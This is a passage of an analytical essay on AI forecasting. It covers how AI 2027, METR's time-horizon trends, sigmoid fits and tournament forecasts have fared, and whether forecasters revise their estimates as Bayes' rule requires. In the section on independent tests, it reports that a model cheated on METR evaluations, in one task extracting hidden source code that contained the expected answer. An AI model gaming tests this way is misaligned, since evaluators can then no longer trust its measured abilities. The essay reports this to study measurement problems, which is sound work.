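The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said most of this shortfall arose because the group had revised its view of the level of the speed-up, not its rate of growth. The group now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed, so its estimate for early 2026 was close to the level it had originally assumed for early 2025.

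Nobody can grade this prediction precisely yet. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited a METR study that found a coding speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this result was biased downwards. It also cited a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged 4 times. Kokotajlo's own estimate was 2 times.

In the same update, the AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. It calculates that at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the increase may come from changes in method. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, on which the scenario had done badly, but also the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been accurate. It also began to estimate the research speed-up separately for public models and models that companies use internally.

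AI 2027's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the scenario used to measure it. The scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", matched events well. Its account of mid-2026, in which China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, was "more of a miss". The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close, as the gap is about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

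In November 2026, two commentators reached opposite conclusions about how events compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that events are several months ahead of it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He relies on a METR study of Anthropic that Anthropic partly redacted. METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026.

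The two numbers are close, but they measure different things. METR compared the overall growth of capabilities in two periods and judged that AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration. The scenario's 1.9 covers only software research and is relative to research done without AI. METR's interval also includes progress both well behind the scenario and ahead of it.

Naam argues that AI progress is falling behind forecasts. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

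The central path that matched METR's data well in early 2026 will soon face a harder test, because it reaches an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. Recent models reportedly have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If their 80% horizon is a quarter of that, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is about 10 hours and would have to double about three and a half more times before January to match the path.

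### Why a good first year proves little

The AI Futures Project converts its grade into a date by slowing the rest of the scenario to match. *AI 2027* places the move from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that move would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it got mid-2028 to mid-2030. This method changes the speed of the forecast but keeps the shape of its curve, including the steep part that nobody has observed yet.

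Pace, measured as forecast time divided by actual time, can be badly misleading if the forecast curve has the wrong shape. Suppose a forecast follows *AI 2027*'s 10% rule, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and starts with a doubling of 4.5 months. If every real doubling takes 4.5 months, the measured pace falls after the first doubling even though the real trend is steady.

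| Doublings completed | Months in the forecast | Months in reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 90% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 36 | 71% |
| 16 | 36.7 | 72 | 51% |

After about a year, the forecast's grade is 90%. A forecaster who stretches the whole curve to match that grade will expect the sixteenth doubling after 41 months, but it will take 72 months. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was just over sixteen doublings away.

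The early grade is high because the first three doublings take about four months each under either rule. Under the 10% rule, the sixteenth takes less than one month. Data from the first year therefore barely change the odds between the two curves. In February, the AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

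A falling grade would be more informative. If the grade drops steadily as the forecast curve steepens, the curve probably has the wrong shape, and no single correction to its speed will fix it. The two overall grades can't show whether this happened, because the group changed the set of predictions between February and August.

### The sigmoid that had already turned

METR had rejected a sigmoid partly because its own fit put the turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues tried again with 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve is

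$$h(d)=\frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon, *d* is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and timing. The best fit had its turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Until the turning point, the horizon gains more hours each month than the month before. Afterwards it gains fewer.

They fitted the curve by minimizing the squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives the strongest models most of the weight. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Without the logarithm, predicting double GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon is an error of 3.5 minutes, while missing GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours by 10% is an error of about 13 minutes, which counts roughly 14 times as much once squared. Years of nearly exponential growth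 therefore had almost no influence on the curve, and the last few models largely determined when it would bend.

A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling must have been below five hours. METR had already given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but that model was not among the 15. The confidence interval for that estimate began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so the estimate alone could not have ruled out the sigmoid. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours was much harder to reconcile with the curve, because even METR's lowest estimate for that model, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

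Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for trends that people declared over too soon. He describes the curve as the researchers' prediction of the likely future, which is somewhat unfair. They wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But they also claimed that the data did not support exponential growth even over short periods, and the next measurements strongly contradicted that claim.

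The paper also models a system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the underlying language model and the other from training it to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid. The first reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues showed mathematically that a series of such sigmoids can look like continuing exponential growth until the last one reaches its inflection point. In their account, what happens next depends on whether researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which no one can predict from the curve.

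This model's projections stay close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. They must therefore also have been far too low for Opus 4.6, which came months before the predicted plateau. Progress could still come in overlapping waves, since a later or larger second wave would fit the new measurements.

| Curve | Mean squared error on the data used to fit it |
|---|---|
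| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two sigmoids multiplied | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Flexible curves multiplied | 512 |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid had by far the lowest error in this comparison, partly because it was the only curve fitted to minimise that particular error, but it failed to predict the next important measurement. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they had too few models to hold any back for a proper test. A close fit to 15 known points is weak evidence that a curve will predict the sixteenth when the curve has three adjustable numbers and the latest few points largely determine its shape.

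### Probabilities from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate forecasting, or experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Participants didn't have to derive their probabilities from priors and likelihoods, so the results test their judgment rather than Bayes' rule.

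Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
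| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These probabilities are likelihoods, so we can use them to compare the two groups. Dividing the experts' probability for each of the four results by the superforecasters', then multiplying the ratios, gives a Bayes factor of about 65. Someone who began with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would then be more than 98% confident in the experts. But this treats the results as independent, when all four probably reflect the same surprise about language models. If she counts them as one typical result, the Bayes factor is about 2.8 and her confidence is 74%.

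Both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. The experts were further off on both questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

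The tournament also allows a rough comparison between human judgment and curve fitting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend program. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur, which favours simple rules, so the result doesn't show that extrapolation works equally well when a trend is about to change.

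The institute now surveys a standing panel on AI. In the April–May 2026 round, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). They revised their forecasts in the direction the earlier errors would suggest, but the forecasts for 2040 won't be tested for many years.

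### One year ahead

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The starting values include results from OpenAI's o3, which some respondents may not have seen.

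| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
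| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The RE-Bench outcome is somewhat uncertain because it covers only five of the seven problems and the strongest models may not have been tested.

Public concern was less than a third of the median forecast, and revenue was almost twice the forecast. Many respondents who explained their revenue forecasts expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure was also too low because its OpenAI portion dated from August 2024. However, tripling the true end-of-2024 total of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion, less than actual revenue.

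Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for the economy. A forecaster may predict a late date for transformative AI because she expects slow benchmark progress, or because she expects fast progress that matters less. The survey can provide evidence against only the first view.

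### Few independent tests

The grades for METR's exponential and for the sigmoid depend heavily on METR's measurement of a single model, Opus 4.6, and the grade for *AI 2027* depends partly on the same series of measurements. If METR's suite overstates the newest systems' abilities, the exponential and the sigmoid were both less wrong than they appear, and actual progress was further behind the *AI 2027* forecast.

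Outcomes are also becoming harder to establish. METR (2026) found in June that its horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The same forecast can therefore get different grades depending on whether such runs count as successes or failures.

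All of this evidence comes from near-term forecasts, mostly about tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November tests, models were worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. A forecaster can be right about coding tasks but wrong about how soon AI will handle work that needs this kind of judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the results are no basis for choosing among their long-term forecasts.

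No forecast of transformative AI itself has come true, and most of the forecast dates are still in the future. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the Bayes factor will be 9 in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, it will be 99/91, or 1.09, in favour of the superforecasters, which is almost no evidence about which group was right.

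## Can a curve forecast be made Bayesian, and do forecasters revise as Bayes' rule requires?

A forecaster who can't tell which growth curve is right can treat each curve as a hypothesis and average the curves' forecasts. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging, and it has five steps.

1. List the shapes that growth might follow, including at least one that levels off.
2. Give each shape a prior probability, and give a prior distribution to each unknown number in its formula, such as the doubling time or the ceiling.
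3. Multiply each shape's prior by the probability of the measurements under that shape, then rescale the products to add up to 1.
4. For each shape, calculate the chance of reaching the chosen level by the chosen date, and average these chances using the new weights.
5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors and report how much the answer changes.

A forecaster who combines several curves has to average probabilities instead of dates, because a curve that levels off too early never reaches the level being forecast, so it has no date to average.

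### A 125-year horizon by the end of 2030

Most of the inputs for this calculation come from the fits in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. For three of the four trends, Moss gives a central date and a 95% interval for when the 50% time horizon reaches 125 years, but not the chance of reaching it by a particular year, so the chances below are approximations. They assume that the wait from January 2026 follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, and that it roughly matches each published date and interval.

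| Trend in ability | Central date | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth) | July 2032 | under 1% |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | about 85% |
| Power law | June 2030 | about 70% |
| Saturating | almost never | about 0% |

Moss found that the power law curves upwards when fitted to the data, so the power law counts here as a second superexponential. If a forecaster splits her superexponential weight evenly between the quadratic and the power law, her answer is about 0.78 times that total weight. The measurements hardly change the weights, so her prior largely determines the answer.

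| Forecaster | Weight on superexponential growth | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that growth is accelerating | 20% | 16% |
| Uses Lifland's weights from April 2025 | 45% | 35% |
| Treats all four trends as equally likely | 50% | 39% |
| Is sure that growth is accelerating | 100% | 78% |

Moss describes a forecaster like the one in the last row and comments, "Your priors rule here." Moving ten points of weight from the linear trend to the superexponential ones raises the answer by almost eight points. Choosing between the quadratic and the power law changes it by at most 15 points, even for someone certain of acceleration.

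The forecast also depends on the definition of success. If the forecaster in the last row requires 80% success on randomly chosen tasks, both central dates move at least a year later and her chance falls from 78% to roughly 40%.

Under equal weights, the average reaches 50% around the end of 2031, well after the central dates of both superexponential trends and seven months before the linear trend's. Publishing only this date would also hide the 25% chance that the horizon never reaches the threshold.

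Colleagues can disagree as much as critics do about how to weight forecasting models. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models in 2022, one respondent gave a weight of 0.42 to Cotra's biological anchors and 0.50 to Davidson's semi-informative priors, while another gave them 0.83 and 0.08. Three respondents' individual weights, applied to the same five models, give a 26%, 39% or 41% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050.

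### Priors inside each curve

In the third step, the forecaster makes a less obvious judgment about which parameter values to allow. The probability of the measurements under a curve is an average over all those values, including ones that fit badly.

Suppose the forecaster gives even odds to an exponential and a quadratic and, to be open-minded, lets the quadratic's curvature vary over a wide range. If only a tenth of that range fits the data, and fits it as well as the exponential does, then the quadratic's average likelihood is about a tenth of the exponential's. Her odds become 10 to 1 against the quadratic, and her chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 falls from about 43% to 8%. If half the range fits the data, the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance is 28%. Allowing a wide range of curvatures has therefore made acceleration look much less likely.

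Moss's published scores can't replace this calculation. Treating them as ordinary log-likelihoods would turn a six-point gap, which Moss counts as a tie, into odds of about 400 to 1 in favor of the curve with the better score.

### When every curve on the list is false

If none of the listed hypotheses is true, more data can make a forecaster almost certain of a falsehood.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster tosses a fair coin but considers only two equally wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 tosses she sees 55 heads and 45 tails. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time, yet the Bayes factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of 60%. A different 100 tosses could easily have left her just as confident of 40%.

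The list of AI trends leaves out a straight line with a break around the arrival of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Moss had wanted to try one, but the main data set didn't go back far enough, and Moss skipped it when adding the older data because the programs took so long to run. A forecaster who averages only Moss's four smooth trends gives no weight to the possibility that progress changed pace once, although Epoch AI's comparison of curves mostly favoured a single change.

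Adding that trend would help, but no list will be complete. She can also reserve some probability for "none of these", although she has to guess what that hypothesis predicts. Brendan Halstead did something similar in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts. His model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This is the same as keeping 75% of the weight on the model and putting 25% on an alternative that gives 30% and 50% for those dates.

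Lifland had made a larger allowance in April 2025, when his model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 but he gave 2030 as his own. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Adjustments like these address an error that the averaging formula can't reveal, though they aren't calculated.

### Three methods that agree

The August forecasts are also weighted averages, but over methods rather than growth laws. The AI Futures Project made three separate estimates of when an automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster then chose how to weight the three.

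In the group's simplified version of the speed-up method, Kokotajlo thought AI was making engineers work twice as fast, an excess of 1 over their unaided speed of 1. He expected the excess to double every five months and thought an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, an excess of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the excess doubles every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date is late November 2027.

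All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be, because the methods share a model of how computing power and research grow, and the same people chose the inputs for each. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland set his own values for the simple speed-up model after seeing what it predicted.

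### Why a Bayesian can't expect to revise in a known direction

Suppose a forecaster is about to see a new measurement, which could have any of several results *e*. Averaging her future probabilities for a hypothesis *H*, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, gives

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H\mid e)=\sum_e P(H\text{ and }e)=P(H)$$

The average of a Bayesian forecaster's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must equal her present probability. If, on average, she expects next month's models to raise her probability of AGI by 2030, she should raise it now. She can still think a small rise is more likely than a fall, as long as the possible fall is correspondingly larger.

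Bayes' rule requires a forecaster to expect no change, on average, in her probabilities when new evidence arrives, but this doesn't apply to medians, the dates that forecasters usually publish. A forecaster who gives 60% to AGI in 2028 and 40% to AGI in 2040 has a median of 2028. If an experiment is equally likely to raise the 60% to 90% or lower it to 30%, the average is still 60%. But her median will stay at 2028 in the first case and move to 2040 in the second, so she can expect it to move six years later on average. Medians also tend to move later as years pass without AGI and rule out the early dates.

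Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that compares how much a forecaster's probabilities move with how much her uncertainty falls. They measure movement by the square of each change in probability, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. For a change from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the averages of the two must match:

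$$E[(p_1-p_0)^2]=E[p_1^2]-p_0^2=p_0(1-p_0)-E[p_1(1-p_1)]$$

Both steps use the rule that the average of *p*₁ is *p*₀. The forecaster adds up the squares of her revisions and compares the total with the overall fall in uncertainty. Across many questions, if the total is larger than the fall, she is probably overreacting to news, and if it is smaller, she is reacting too weakly.

For example, going from 50% to 70% and back twice produces a total movement of 0.16 and no fall in uncertainty. A single record like this could be bad luck, because movement and the fall in uncertainty have to match only on average.

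A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty about when an automated coder would arrive. The project replied that uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise in a particular year. If progress disappoints, the probability moves into later years and spreads over more of them. The project is right about the average, and a wider forecast after a slow year isn't necessarily a mistake.

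### How two forecasters changed their dates

Few people have documented their changes of mind as fully as Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their median forecasts for AGI up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 row uses the project's next update, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
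|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | | | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | | |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland revised his AGI date five times, always to an earlier one. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times in a row between 2018 and 2022, and moved it later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026.

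Long runs like these can mean that forecasters react too little to each piece of news and catch up gradually. They can also occur without any mistake. If AGI is close, a forecaster who began with doubts will revise mostly in one direction as evidence accumulates. If she follows Bayes' rule, she cannot expect this drift in advance, but it will often be visible in hindsight. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work together and follow the same AI models, so their records are not independent.

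The reversals of 2025 and 2026 look more suspicious under Augenblick and Rabin's test. Kokotajlo's median of 2027 in January 2025 implies about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Suppose the chance had dropped to 20% by January 2026 (he didn't publish this number) and was back at 50% in November 2026. The total movement would be 0.18, with no fall in uncertainty. A Bayesian who starts at 50% should expect a total of 0.25 by the time she learns the answer, so 0.18 would be a lot, though not enough to show that one forecaster violated Bayes' rule.

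Other people's timelines went through a similar cycle. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that timelines shortened sharply in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models came out, and by the end of the year were longer than they had been before those models.

Forecasts in surveys and on forecasting platforms have also moved earlier. In October 2022, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2039, according to Epoch AI. In Metaculus's July 2026 list of questions, the median was October 2032 for AGI and August 2028 for a less demanding "weakly general" AI. In surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 and then 2042 in later ones.

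The group of people behind each median changes over time. Metaculus had 314 forecasters on its AGI question in 2022 and about 1,900 in 2026. Each AI Impacts survey draws its own sample, which in 2022 was the 17% of invited researchers who replied. A median can therefore move because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

### New evidence or a new question?

A Bayesian revision requires evidence about a fixed hypothesis, but Kokotajlo's record includes forecasts of different events. His 2070 figure for 2018 is a rough conversion from a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. In November 2020, when his date moved from 2050 to 2030, he was forecasting the "point of no return", which could come before AGI. In November 2023, he was forecasting the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Some of the apparent movement may come from these changes in the question.

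Newspapers caused further confusion in January 2026 when they reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved later. According to the AI Futures Project, several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one. This exaggerated the shift, because the median comes after the most likely year in a distribution with a long tail of late dates.

Lifland gave varied reasons for revising his AGI forecast. In July 2022 he moved the date from 2060 to 2050 in response to new evidence, as AI had done much better than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025 he moved it from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to his model. That November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model. Correcting a mistake is sensible, but Bayes' rule doesn't cover it, since an ideal Bayesian would already have known what her assumptions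 implied.

The April 2026 revision combined both kinds of reason. The AI Futures Project used new measurements, but Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering that requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months on an exponential with a four-month doubling time. His date moved by roughly a year and a half, so up to about a third of the shift may have come from the lower requirement.

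In August the AI Futures Project changed the target again, making its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. The project had implied in its supplementary material that earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. The dates became slightly earlier, and the clarification makes it harder to tell how much of that change came from evidence.

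### The November 2026 revision

The largest recent revision followed METR's estimate, published on 5 November, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They count it as having arrived when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given even odds in August that it would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

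Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in their August model, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then kept only the simulation runs that matched the new figure. This is a crude form of Bayes' rule, with a likelihood of 1 for runs that match and 0 for the rest. It partly answers the complaint that the group's earlier simulations ignored how well each run fitted the evidence. The median date in the remaining runs was February 2027, three months away. When the runs also had to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because that meant progress had been accelerating less steeply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

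The filter treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR gave a wide range for the overall acceleration. Suppose, using invented likelihoods, that METR would publish such an estimate 60% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. The Bayes factor is then 6, which raises a prior of 4% to only 20%. A forecaster would need much stronger evidence, or a higher prior from other sources, before treating a speed-up of at least 1.7 as established.

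The strength of the evidence is hard to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Naam draws the opposite lesson from OpenAI's and Google's data on real work, and mostly leaves out Anthropic because it hasn't released comparable detail. The two sides rely on evidence from different companies, and a Bayesian would have to use both sets.

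A result is also evidence against a model that gave it less than a 4% chance. The surviving runs come from the edge of the parameter ranges, where the forecasters had less reason to check whether the combinations of values were plausible. In the median surviving run, for instance, AI's judgment about which research to pursue already matched that of a typical human researcher in September. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the model's structure and its inputs, but reached no firm conclusion.

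In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but says many people should have made it months earlier. He asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, given what the AI companies were already saying about their own pace. This applies the no-predictable-revision rule, under which forecasters who could have guessed the report's findings should already have included most of the change in their August probabilities. His criticism is convincing only if the findings were predictable at the time, which is easy to believe in hindsight. He also thinks some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

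### Do guessed numbers help?

titotal's objection to *AI 2027* went beyond its equations. titotal has no complaint about rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objects to presenting them as rigorous research, attaching them to a gripping story, and encouraging people to base life decisions on them. A casual reader who sees the graphs and code may assume that strong evidence lies behind the dates. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that it would only add to the overconfidence, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

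Defenders of explicit forecasts agree that plans should be robust, but point out that "extreme uncertainty" is not enough to decide what to do. Someone who spreads their probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years is very uncertain, and so is someone who gives substantial weight to the AI companies' predictions of a few years, but they would make different plans. People who carry on as normal are also betting on the timing, usually that AGI is far away.

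The table below uses invented payoffs for three plans to show when the chance of early AGI matters. The last column gives each plan's worst average payoff if that chance could be anywhere from 16% to 78%, the range of answers to the 125-year question above.

| Plan | AGI comes early | AGI comes late | Worst average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early AGI | 10 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Prepare for late AGI | 0 | 10 | 2.2 |
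| Hedge | 6 | 7 | 6.2 |

If the hedge is available, it is the safest choice across the whole range, and the exact probability matters much less. titotal's advice works well here, though the forecaster still needed a rough range to apply it. Without the hedge, preparing for early AGI is better only if its chance exceeds 44%. Her range includes values above and below 44%, so she still has to judge the probability. Good hedges may be scarce in AI policy, where someone who expects AGI within three years might seek influence over laws now, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade building expertise.

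The November revision supports both sides of this dispute. Because the August model quantified the speed-up, the AI Futures Project could see within three months that something was badly wrong with either the model or METR's estimate. The same evidence would not have contradicted a vague forecast of rapid progress. But in August the group had said it felt somewhat more confident because its modelling had improved and its three methods agreed. titotal had warned about this kind of confidence, which comes from the amount of modelling rather than from success at predicting new results.
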